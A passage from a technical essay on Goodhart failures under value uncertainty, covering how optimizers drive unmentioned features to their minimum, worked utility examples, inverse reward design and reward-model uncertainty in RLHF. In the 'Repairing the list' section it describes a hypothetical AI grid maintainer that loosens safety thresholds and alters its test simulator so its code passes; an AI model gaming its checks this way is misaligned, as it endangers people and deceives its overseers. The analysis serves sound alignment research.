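An agent can compromise between its hypotheses and still change the world drastically. If the paperclip and staple system finds an efficient enough hybrid, it will turn everything it can reach into hybrids, which satisfies both of its hypotheses but no human. The people in Forethought's example would devote all their resources to a single good. The gardener with curved utilities has a similar incentive on a smaller scale. If digging up the terrace makes room for ten more beds, it can plant 66 beds of vegetables and 44 of flowers instead of 60 and 40, which scores higher under both hypotheses.

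Diminishing returns slow this expansion but don't stop it, because each additional unit still adds some utility. With r = 1, each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the mixture utility, so an agent that loses nothing else by expanding will keep doubling it. Demski argues in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a plan unlike anything people have judged deserves less trust even when it scores better under every plausible hypothesis, because nobody has checked the scores for plans like that.

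## Features that no value hypothesis mentions

When the gardener digs up the terrace to make room for ten more beds, its score rises under both hypotheses, because neither mentions the terrace. The owners may have eaten breakfast there every morning. Neither hypothesis mentions the lawn they want for their children either. Even if the gardener weighs vegetables against flowers carefully and allows for diminishing returns on both, one more bed always adds a little to its score, while a patch of grass adds nothing.

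The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine*. A system that optimizes a function of only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Armstrong quoted the passage in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* when he conceded that averaging over value hypotheses cannot make up for a variable that none of them includes.

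### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, showed when Russell's "often" becomes "always". They describe the world as a list of features, each with a numerical value, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty. True utility depends on all the features, and the agent's proxy depends on only some of them. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

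- Each feature has a lower bound.
- The features compete for limited resources. A continuous cost function determines which outcomes the agent can afford, and raising any one feature while the others stay the same always costs more.
- Raising any feature that the proxy mentions always raises the proxy, which never levels off.
- The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

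If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every unmentioned feature ends at its lower bound.

To see why, suppose that the agent has settled on an outcome in which some unmentioned feature is still above its lower bound. The agent can lower that feature slightly without changing its score, because the proxy doesn't depend on the feature, and this frees some resources. It can use them to slightly increase a feature that the proxy does mention, which raises the score. So the original outcome did not maximize the proxy, and the agent would not have settled on it.

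Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer's proxy rewards only ad revenue and engagement quality. If no feature can fall below zero, the best ranking has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. An agent that maximizes the proxy chooses a ranking with about 7.1 of each rewarded feature and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the example, true utility rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two features they put in the proxy.

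They also remark that driving the unmentioned features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", because the theorem is about the features, not true utility. The proof never uses true utility. Their model assumes that people always want more of every feature. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the work, called this assumption unjustified, but Neth points out that the theorem holds without it. The theorem therefore also covers proxies that are merely correlated with what people want. If people care only about x, and an agent maximizes y because the two used to rise together, the agent will drive x to its minimum once x and y compete for resources.

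### From one proxy to a mixture

If no hypothesis gives a score that depends on some feature z, changing z alters none of the terms in Σ pᵢ · Uᵢ, so it does not alter the sum. The mixture utility therefore depends only on features that at least one hypothesis includes, and the theorem applies to all the others. The proof needs just one feature that always raises the average, so that the agent can gain by moving resources to it from z, and the hypotheses can disagree about everything else.

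The average may even omit features that some hypotheses mention, as it did when the fruit buyer's two hypotheses about pears cancelled. A buyer who maximizes that average treats pears like any unmentioned feature, and will give up all of them if that frees enough money for one more apple.

Combining the hypotheses in some other way doesn't add features that they all omit. For example, the lowest of their scores and Demski's weighted product both depend only on features that at least one hypothesis includes. Neth considers requiring the agent to do well on every proxy in a set, as some machine learning researchers do, but notes that the whole set can still miss features that matter if nobody can measure them.

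Averaging over hypotheses helps because it protects more features. A designer who bets on one hypothesis protects only the features in that hypothesis, and every other hypothesis with a positive probability may add some. This is the strongest case for Armstrong's advice to account for all uncertainty. A hypothesis can also cover a feature that no designer thought of. Suppose one of the gardener's hypotheses is that the best garden is the one the owners would approve of after walking round it. Under this hypothesis, a garden's score depends on the lawn if the owners care about the lawn, even though nobody listed it as a feature. The score doesn't depend on lead in the soil, which the owners can't see.

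### A worked example

Suppose there are three features, x, y and z, each with a lower bound of zero. They are equally valuable, so true utility is x + y + z. The agent can bring about any outcome with 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20, which is Neth's resource limit with a third feature added. Today the world has 2.5 of each feature, for a true utility of 7.5. The agent considers up to three hypotheses, and under each one only a single feature has value.

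| What the agent maximizes | x | y | z | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (status quo) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| x alone | 4.17 | 0 | 0 | 4.17 |
| x and y, weights 0.5 each | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 | 6.50 |
| x and y at 0.475 each, z at 0.05 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 | 6.50 |
| x and y at 0.45 each, z at 0.1 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 1 | 7.34 |
| x and y at 0.4 each, z at 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| All three, equal weights | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 8.21 |

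The last row is the true optimum. Averaging over x and y does much better than betting on x, but it still leaves people worse off than they are today. Today's world uses only about 17 of the 20 units of resources, so the agent can first use the remaining 3 on x and y without reducing z, which raises true utility to 8.18, almost the maximum. It then moves resources from z to x and y, and true utility falls to 6.50, dropping below today's level when z is down to about 1.2.

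If the weight on z is 0.05 or less, the agent does exactly what it would do if no hypothesis mentioned z. With 3.25 of x and no z, adding a little more x takes about 9.5 times as many resources as adding a little z. The agent therefore adds z only if its weight is more than 1/9.5 of the weight on x, which happens above 0.05. Even with a weight of 0.1, the agent leaves people slightly worse off than today. The weight has to reach about 0.12 before they gain.

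A larger budget helps improbable features but not unmentioned ones. If the budget rises from 20 to 200, the weight z needs before it receives anything falls from 0.05 to 0.005. If z has a weight of 0.1, the agent falls short of the true optimum by 0.87 with either budget. But if no hypothesis mentions z, z stays at zero whatever the budget, and the shortfall grows from 1.71 to 4.90.

Armstrong made a similar distinction in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He considered an agent that knows a list of variables but not which of them matter, and argued that designers can be a little careless about the probabilities as long as the list includes every variable that matters. The example supports him, though a probability can be too low to help.

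A proxy can also fail when it includes every feature people care about. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, from the group Dovetail Research, extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to proxies that rise with every such feature but may weigh them differently than people do. For any point on the Pareto frontier (the outcomes in which no feature can rise without another falling), however bad, some proxy of this kind has its maximum there or arbitrarily close by. In the three-feature world, an agent with weights of 0.9 on x and 0.05 on each of the others ends at 4.17, as it would if its proxy omitted y and z. The group's example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. These results show only that such proxies exist, and the group acknowledges that it has no estimate of how likely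 training is to produce one.

### Compactness, and why Neth replaces it

The theorem implies that z ends at its minimum, and how bad that is depends on true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Roughly, for any level of true utility, moving the world far enough in any direction either violates the resource constraint or makes the world worse than that level. More exactly, the outcomes at or above the level that satisfy the resource constraint form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower bounds on the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if optimizing every incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that some unmentioned feature can fall far enough.

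The three-feature world meets the condition. The sum of x and y can never exceed 6.64, however much z the agent gives up. Suppose z can fall to −5, for example because it measures people's welfare and −5 means misery. An agent that maximizes the even mixture of x and y would lower z to −5 to gain another 0.14 of x and y combined, leaving true utility at 1.64. If z can fall to −10, true utility ends at −3.36.

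Neth finds Compactness too weak because the proviso about the lower bound lets the condition hold in a world where maximizing the proxy makes people better off. If today's world had 2 of each feature instead of 2.5, its true utility would be 6, and the agent that leaves out z would raise it to 6.50. The agent would take more from z if z weren't already at zero, so "the lower bound rescues us", as Neth puts it.

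Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes any true utility that has a lower bound. Suppose the sum of the features is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by a smooth, increasing curve. People would rank all outcomes as before, and an agent with an incomplete proxy would end up in the same place. But every feasible outcome now scores above 0, including those with hugely negative features, so the set of feasible outcomes at or above 0 is unbounded and Compactness fails. Neth sees no reason why Goodhart failures should require that things could get infinitely bad. He adds that unbounded utility functions cause other problems in decisions under uncertainty.

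He replaces Compactness with Minimal Balance and Actual Balance, the two tests that Armstrong's robot could fail. In the three-feature world with z unmentioned, Minimal Balance holds because the best outcome contains 2.74 of z, so no agent that drives z to zero can reach it. Actual Balance, which compares the result with today's world, also holds, because today's world has some z and a true utility of 7.5, while the best affordable outcome without z has only 6.50. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, since if every outcome without z is worse than today's world, none of them can be the best. Only Actual Balance avoids the first problem with Compactness, because Minimal Balance can hold even where maximizing the proxy makes people better off, as happens when today's world has 2 of each feature.

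These conditions also assume less about values. Compactness depends on how much outcomes differ in utility, whereas Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes and Minimal Balance requires only a set of best outcomes. Someone who doubts, as Demski does, that a true utility function exists can still think that a world without any friendship would be worse than ours. That is enough to show that an agent whose hypotheses all omit friendship will do harm if friendship competes with the features they include.

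Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. If today's world has 2 of each feature, its total is 6, and Actual Balance fails because an outcome with no z can reach 6.50. Losing only y or only z might have been bearable, but an agent that maximizes x alone reduces both to zero and ends at 4.17.

Whether Actual Balance holds in practice depends on which feature is missing. Neth argues for it on the grounds that the world is already somewhat balanced and that there is some reason for the way things are. In his example of a university department, no number of extra papers could make up for the papers having no significance. That seems right for significance, but it is less obvious for the terrace, which the owners might gladly give up for ten more beds. A long list of hypotheses makes it more likely that any omitted features are like the terrace, but one important omission is enough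 for the theorem to apply.

Neth notes that these results are about the long run. They don't show how fast an unmentioned feature falls or how far a proxy can be optimized before it fails. An agent with modest abilities may stop near the 8.18 in the example and never reach 6.50.

### When neglect does little harm

The theorem doesn't apply if lowering the unmentioned feature frees no resources. The gardener has no reason to block the view of the stars, because that wouldn't make room for vegetables. But it has no reason to protect the view either, so it might spoil the view by accident with lamps that make the plants grow faster. Which features compete for resources also depends on what the agent can do. A gardener with a trowel leaves the terrace alone because it can't lift the stones, but with an excavator it could clear the terrace to plant more vegetables.

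An unmentioned feature can be safe because it supports a mentioned one. None of the gardener's hypotheses mentions worms, but vegetables and flowers grow better in soil with worms in it, so the gardener looks after them. In the three-feature world, suppose each unit of z also adds 4 to the resource limit. An agent that maximizes the even mixture of x and y now keeps about 2.5 of z, and true utility ends at 9.74. The best outcome has about 4 of z and a true utility of 10.64. The agent keeps only as much z as helps it get x and y, which is less than people want. It would also stop keeping z if it found a better way to get x and y, just as the gardener would stop looking after worms if it learned to grow everything in tanks of nutrients.

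People may also lose nothing if the resources the feature requires would produce more value elsewhere. In one of Neth's examples, the agent can choose any combination with x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The agent reduces x to zero, which also maximizes true utility, because a unit of resources produces twice as much value when used for y as when used for x.

The terrace can also survive if the value hypotheses can be fully satisfied. If the owners want exactly 100 vegetable beds and the gardener already has them, it gains nothing by taking the terrace. In a mixture, however, every hypothesis must have such a limit. If even one hypothesis with positive probability always values another bed, more beds will still raise the average once the gardener has satisfied the others, so it will take the terrace.

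Where neglect is harmful, the lower bound limits the damage. If z cannot fall below 2, the agent that leaves it out ends with 3 each of x and y, and true utility is 8, which is higher than today. The limit might be natural or imposed by people, such as a fence round the terrace. Whoever puts up the fence needs to know only that the terrace matters, not how many beds it is worth. But a specific ban protects only what someone thought to include, as with Armstrong's robot, which avoided the baby but crushed the vases.

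The lower bound is much less comforting if people can't do without the feature. Suppose true utility is the product x · y · z instead of the sum. Today's world then scores 15.6, and the agent that maximizes the mixture of x and y lowers the score to 0, although no feature has gone below zero. Armstrong's intuition about friendship and fun suggests that human values are somewhat like this. That intuition is a reason to expect sensible compromises among the features in the mixture, but it also implies a severe loss when a feature is left out.

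### Repairing the list

Marklund and colleagues say it is still unclear whether catastrophes like the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are easy to avoid. Designers who notice that a proxy omits something can usually add it. For example, suppose an AI system maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the system loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its designers could patch the reward to rule out either change, and Marklund and colleagues agree that no single bad outcome is inevitable. But they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. For a mixture, that means there are too many features for anyone to be confident that the hypotheses cover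 them all.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the unmentioned features fixed, so that the agent can improve only what its proxy mentions. This works very well in the three-feature world. With z fixed at 2.5, the even mixture of x and y ends at 8.18, and with both y and z fixed, even the proxy for x alone ends at 8.12. The method is hard to apply because someone must make the agent leave alone a large set of features that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to do this by limiting an agent's effect on the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly. The method also keeps bad things as they are, so if today's world had almost no z, the agent would leave it that way.

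Their other proposal is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This gives no protection if the agent might destroy a great deal of z for a tiny gain in x, and the best guaranteed result is then to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the agent never wastes resources. People can then look at how much true utility one more unit of resources would add through each feature, and put the features with the highest values in the proxy. Small enough steps are then certain to increase true utility. If people let the agent trade only between the features with the highest and lowest values at each step, and hold every other feature fixed, the world converges to the true optimum. In the example, people who found the world with 3.25 of x and y and no z would see that a unit of resources produces 9.5 times as much z as x, and tell the agent to exchange some x for z.

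Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature, and true utility as well, when they used a proxy because they couldn't. He suggests a more modest rule of stopping the agent when things start getting worse, improving the proxy and starting again. People would need only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. In the three-feature world they would have to stop the agent as soon as it began to draw on z, when x and y were still going up and the harm was small. Neth expects that moment to be hard to recognize, because people may not be able to measure what is falling, its effects may be delayed, and something other than the agent may be causing the change.

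## Untested situations in which all hypotheses are wrong together

Even a complete list of features would not make the mixture safe, because every hypothesis can include a feature and still be wrong about how much of it people want. Suppose an agent controls the heating in a house. In its records, people chose between temperatures from 15 to 25 degrees and always picked the warmer one. The agent has dozens of value hypotheses that fit these records. They differ on whether each extra degree is worth as much as the last or less, but warmer is better under all of them. An average of rising functions also rises, so the mixture utility is highest at the heater's limit of 40 degrees. People's true utility is 0 at 15 degrees, rises by one point per degree to 10 at 25, and then falls by nine points per degree to −125 at 40.

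More records of the same kind would not have helped, because a hypothesis under which utility keeps rising and one under which it falls beyond 25 degrees give the same probability to every recorded choice. If the designers started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "keeps rising", they are still 99 to 1 after a million records. The agent is then 99% sure that 40 degrees is better than 25, and that confidence comes entirely from the prior.

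For the same reason, it matters little how many hypotheses agree. Dozens of hypotheses fitted to one set of records are no more reliable about 40 degrees than one of them. Their agreement would mean more if some were based on other evidence, such as medical studies of heatstroke.

When the hypotheses agree, the agent also has no reason to ask questions. The fruit buyer called the household because the answer could change what it bought. If every hypothesis favours 40 degrees, the agent expects that no answer would change its plan, so it won't give up anything to ask.

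### The weight a dissenting hypothesis needs

Now add one hypothesis under which utility falls above 25 degrees, and call it the dissenting hypothesis. Let its weight be w. Above 25, each degree adds g points under the other hypotheses and costs k times as much, k · g points, under the dissenting one. One more degree then changes the mixture utility by

(1 − w) · g − w · k · g = g · [1 − w · (1 + k)].

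This is negative when w is greater than 1 / (1 + k), and the agent then stops at 25 degrees.

| Loss per degree as a multiple of the others' gain (k) | Weight that stops the rise |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% |
| 3 | more than 25% |
| 9 | more than 10% |
| 99 | more than 1% |

With equal gains and losses, the threshold is Demski's one half. When the loss is nine times the gain, as in the house example, a weight just over 10% is enough. Because k compares points under different hypotheses, it also depends on how the designers scaled those points.

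The switch at the threshold is abrupt, as it was for Armstrong's robot. With a weight of 9% on the dissenting hypothesis, the agent heats the house to 40 degrees, and with 11% it stops at 25. The same total weight has less effect when it is split between hypotheses with different turning points. Suppose utility starts to fall at 27 degrees under one hypothesis and at 35 under another, each with a weight of 5.5% and k = 9. Neither has enough weight alone, so the agent passes 27 and stops only at 35, where utility is falling under both and their combined weight is 11%. If the turning point is really at 27, people lose 72 points.

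The threshold is less abrupt when k changes with temperature. Suppose that utility is ln(1 + x) under the other hypotheses, where x is the number of degrees above 15, and that it falls by one point per degree above 25 under the dissenting hypothesis. The others' gain per degree is 1/11 at 25 degrees and 1/26 at 40, so k rises from 11 to 26. A dissenting hypothesis with a weight of 5% stops the temperature rise at 33 degrees, where k reaches 19. Diminishing returns therefore help a hypothesis with a small weight stop the rise, but only if utility falls under at least one hypothesis as the temperature rises.

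A dissenting hypothesis can be useful even when its weight is too low to stop the agent. With a weight of 5% and k = 9, going straight to 40 degrees adds 0.95 × 15 − 0.05 × 135 = 7.5 points of mixture utility. An agent that first learns which hypothesis is right, and stays at 25 degrees if it is the dissenting one, expects to gain 0.95 × 15 = 14.25 points. A reliable answer is therefore worth up to 6.75 points. Checking with people first, as one of Demski's commenters proposed, works well in this case.

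### Lava at test time

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes a systematic way to maintain such doubts. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot, Rob, to walk to a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Rob then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary value, so Rob may walk straight into it.

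Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants, and only in the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. Their model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward function the better the resulting behaviour is, by her true reward, in the training environment. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares Rob crosses. If w* stands for the true weights and φ for the average feature counts when Rob follows the written function in training, the probability that Alice writes that function is proportional to

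exp(β · w* · φ),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ is zero whatever function she writes, and the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, Rob's beliefs about lava after reading Alice's function are exactly what they were before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that two reward functions that would produce similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote.

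In the house example, a reward function written by someone who was thinking of 15 to 25 degrees is therefore no evidence about how good or bad 40 degrees would be.

Keeping uncertainty about the reward is not enough, because an agent can still discard it by averaging. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in their appendix that planning with the posterior mean would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". For example, if positive and negative weights on lava are equally probable, they cancel, and the agent plans as if lava had no effect on the reward.

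Rob is therefore made risk-averse. He draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case score across the sample. Suppose a route through three lava squares takes 5 steps, a route around them takes 9, and each step costs one point. Lava is harmless under most hypotheses and costs 10 points a square under the rest. The shortcut saves 4 points if lava is harmless and loses 26 if it is harmful, so k, the ratio of loss to gain, is 6.5. A robot that maximizes the average score goes around only if the harmful hypotheses have a combined weight above about 13%, whereas a robot that plans for the worst case goes around if its sample includes even one of them.

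Adding a different constant to each hypothesis doesn't change which option has the best average score, but it can change which has the best worst case. If the constants give one of two actions a score of zero under every hypothesis, a robot planning for the worst case picks that action unless the other scores above zero under all of them. Worst-case planning therefore requires someone to choose a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, including one that gives the starting position the same score under every function, so that a very uncertain robot stays where it is. The best in their tests was the average set of features that Rob would have met in training, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. The team also found that looking for the worst function separately at each step was substantially more reliable than looking once for the whole route.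 A small sample may contain no single function that gives every terrain a low score.

In the experiments, the training maps were grids of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. A robot that took the reward function literally often crossed the lava, while the cautious robot reliably avoided it when the features indicated each terrain directly. The cautious robot also avoided the lava in a harder version, where it received only 50 numbers per square and none of them was a label for lava. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that had learned only dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could easily mistake a lava square for a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a reward function, linear in the raw numbers, that matched behaviour planned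 on terrain the classifier had already labelled, and also work out how uncertain that function was.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including "a giant pot of gold". The method also needs a prior that gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as colours and its reward had to be linear in them, perhaps no available reward function would penalise lava and still score the other terrain correctly. Then no hypothesis in the sample would penalise lava, and planning for the worst case would not help.

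### Work since 2025

The idea of keeping a distribution over objectives has spread to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) infers the objectives a language model implicitly optimizes from its behaviour. It criticizes earlier methods for returning a single overconfident estimate or not addressing the fact that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. It cites *Inverse Reward Design*, but its purpose is to audit trained models rather than to make them plan cautiously.

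Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) reproduce a small version of the lava problem in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent watches one expert demonstration on a small grid where it knows the reward of every square but one. The demonstration is consistent with that square being either good or bad to cross. When the agent plans with the posterior mean reward, it values the route across the square at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2, so it crosses. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the mean reward, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent goes around.

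The larger test used 100 random grids of 64 squares, with expert demonstrations covering at most 25 squares. Scores ran from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the best policy under the true reward. With an accurate but slow method of sampling the posterior, an agent that maximized the mean scored 75.4 and a cautious agent that maximized its average over the worst tenth of cases scored 75.8, so caution did not measurably lower the score. With the paper's own faster approximation, caution lowered the score from 70.8 to 66.9 and barely improved results in the worst tenth of cases. The grids had ordinary rewards drawn at random and no equivalent of lava, so these results provide little evidence about caution where a disaster is possible.

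The guarantee in Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, makes the boundary between tested and untested situations explicit. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r in the situations that some reference policy visits, and they choose the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward with that correlation. Let G be how far a policy raises the average proxy score, in standard deviations, and D a measure of how far it departs from the reference policy's pattern of visits. The policy's true reward then improves on the reference policy's by at least

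r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(D − G²).

With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation by spending all its time in half of the situations the reference policy visits has D = 1 and a guaranteed improvement of 0.8. If it gets the same gain by keeping to a quarter of them, D is 3 and improvement is no longer guaranteed. Where the reference policy never goes, the assumed correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be. An agent that followed this rule in the house would never go above 25 degrees. In experiments on five simulated tasks, the policies of Liu and colleagues did better in the worst case than those from an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy but trusts a single proxy.

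Averaging and planning for the worst case are the two ends of one scale, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on human judgements. It relies on reward models, networks trained to score an AI system's outputs as a person would. From scores r, Hahami and colleagues derive the cautious score

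−β · ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where β here sets how much caution to apply. A very large β gives the plain average and a β near zero gives the lowest score. They illustrate it with ten reward models, of which eight rate a suspect answer highly and two flag it. Say the eight give it 1 point, the two give it −2, and all ten give an ordinary answer 0. The average is 0.4, so averaging favours the suspect answer. The two models have a combined weight of 20% and would need a penalty more than four times the others' gain to prevent this. The cautious score drops below zero once β is less than about 2.2. But it always lies between the lowest and the highest of the ten scores, so if all ten reward models make the same mistake, no value of β corrects it.

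### Does a common origin protect the true utility?

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski describes the hypotheses as candidate generalizations of the same data, which makes it hard to satisfy some while entirely failing others, including the true utility if it is among them. This also counts in favour of averaging, but he doubts that it is enough.

In the house example, anything that satisfies one hypothesis between 15 and 25 degrees also satisfies the dissenting one, as the argument predicts. Above 25 the hypotheses disagree, and their agreement below 25 doesn't limit how far the true utility can fall. The argument protects people only while the agent stays in situations the data cover, and Demski expects a strong search to leave them unless some familiar plan already achieves the maximum score.

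One commenter replied that a sensible agent would look for its own blind spots. He imagined someone caring for a pet alien that can say little about what it likes. Before trying an unusual idea, a careful owner would try to think of a hypothesis that fits everything the alien has done so far but under which the idea would kill it. If such a hypothesis is true and the owner fails to think of it, he wrote, the owner probably isn't very smart.

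This would work in the house, since "too much heat is dangerous" is easy to invent and fits the records. But the agent must be able to represent the hypothesis, which it cannot do if it is limited to straight lines through the temperature data. The new hypothesis also needs a weight. If the weight is tiny, the hypothesis changes nothing unless k is huge. But if the agent may invent losses of any size, a weight of one in a million is enough once k passes about a million, and the agent can invent such a loss for almost any plan, including leaving the heating alone.

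The same commenter suggested that the agent assume by default that an untested option is worth no more than the average, and need a good deal of evidence to believe otherwise. If the default for every temperature above 25 degrees is the average over the tested range, 5 points, the agent stays at 25 degrees and collects 10 points. Untested options are easy to identify when there is only one variable, but a plan that affects hundreds of variables will almost always combine them in a way nobody has tried. The agent would therefore also need a rule for how unusual a combination must be before the default applies.

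## Comparing the scales of rival utility functions

In the heated house, a dissenting hypothesis with a weight just over 10% stopped the agent at 25 degrees, because each further degree lost nine points under that hypothesis and gained one point under the others. This calculation treats a point under one hypothesis as equal in value to a point under another. The utility functions don't define an exchange rate between their points, so someone has to choose one.

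Doubling all of a household's utilities, or adding the same constant to each, changes none of its choices, so its preferences fix only the ratios between differences in utility. If it is indifferent between a melon for certain and a coin toss for ten apples or nothing, the melon's utility lies halfway between that of nothing and that of ten apples, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that utility functions alone therefore give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka.

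Adding a constant to one hypothesis's utility function doesn't change which action maximizes the probability-weighted average, but multiplying it by a positive constant a can, because the hypothesis's effective weight changes from its probability p to pa. Armstrong draws the same distinction in *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*.

Suppose an agent is 99% sure of a hypothesis whose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% sure of a rival whose scores run from 0 to 1,000, and it can fully satisfy either but not both. Satisfying the probable hypothesis is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and satisfying the rival is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the agent satisfies the rival. It would do the same if the rival had any probability above about 0.1%. If the designers had counted the rival's points in thousands, satisfying it would have been worth only 0.01, and the agent would have satisfied the probable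 hypothesis instead.

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives an example in which the units are not carelessly chosen. An agent is 99% sure that the average welfare of the people in a world is what matters, and 1% sure that the total is. It can create one person with a welfare of 2, or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. The single person scores 2 on both views. The thousand people have an expected score of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so the agent creates them. Suppose the agent also gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a view on which average welfare is multiplied by two to the power of the population, and can create ten thousand people with a welfare of one millionth each. It then chooses that option, whose expected score is higher than the others by a number with about 2,900 digits.

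Armstrong's worry about hypotheses that are easy to satisfy is also about scale. Such hypotheses attract an agent's effort provided they are not too unlikely, and he compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The comparison is apt if the scales contain errors. Among a hundred equally probable linear hypotheses, the one that gets all the effort may be the one whose scale the designers most overstated. Armstrong proposes normalizing the hypotheses first. He thinks any standard method removes this problem completely, though he grants that each introduces small distortions.

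### Methods of normalization

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong describes most of the methods as versions of one idea. These methods pick a worse situation and a better one, then rescale the utility functions so that someone with any of them would give up the same amount of utility to move from the worse to the better. They differ mainly in which situations they use.

- **Equal range** uses the worst and best available options, so every function runs from 0 to 1: Û = (U − min U) / (max U − min U). Ted Lockhart, a philosopher, proposed it for rival moral theories, and Demski's one-half threshold assumes it.
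- **Equal variance** uses the spread of scores across all the options: Û = (U − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation.
- **Max-mean** uses a random choice and the best choice: Û = (U − μ) / (max U − μ). Armstrong liked this method because an agent's job is to move the world from a random outcome to the best one.
- **Random dictator** replaces the random choice with a lottery that picks a hypothesis according to its probability and then does whatever is best under it: Û = U / (U(best option) − average of U over the lottery). Armstrong proposed this in September 2019 in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*.

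Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by "equal say", the principle that equally probable moral theories should have equal influence on decisions, and argue that equal range fails this test. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% sure of a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer at her door is looking for her family. Equal range makes one lie as bad under the second theory as the whole distance between the two extremes under the first. If each life counts as one unit, saving her family of four covers only one five-billionth of that distance, so under equal range Sophie must tell the truth. This would hold even if she gave the second theory a probability of only one in a hundred million.

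Equalizing variance gives a different result because variance depends on where most options fall. Suppose there are 100 options. Under an absolutist theory, half score 0 and half score 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Under a theory with rare extremes, 98 options score 0.5, one scores 0 and one scores 1, so the standard deviation is about 0.07. Rescaling the theories to equal variance makes the second theory's range about seven times as wide as the first's.

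Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also support equal variance with a geometric argument. With two options, a utility function is a point in the plane, such as (−4, 1) or (3, 4). A function that gives both options the same value lies on the diagonal and can't influence any choice. The point (−4, 1) is about 3.54 from the diagonal and (3, 4) is about 0.71 from it, so the first has five times as much influence. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance. But if distance is instead measured as the largest gap on any single option, the same argument leads to equal range.

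A second argument, borrowed from the theory of voting, assumes complete ignorance about how the agent will divide its probability between theories. A tiny increase in one theory's probability would improve the agent's decision by that theory's own standard, and equal variance is the only method that makes this gain the same for all theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that equal variance is the best statistical method of this kind, but they do not argue that such methods are better than other ways of comparing theories.

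Armstrong, who worked on the question with them, came to a different view. He reported that no method was clearly superior in every way, and that equal range, which he called the dumbest, had the best formal properties. For example, it is the only one of the statistical methods above that ignores copies of an option. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give four options with these scores:

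| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

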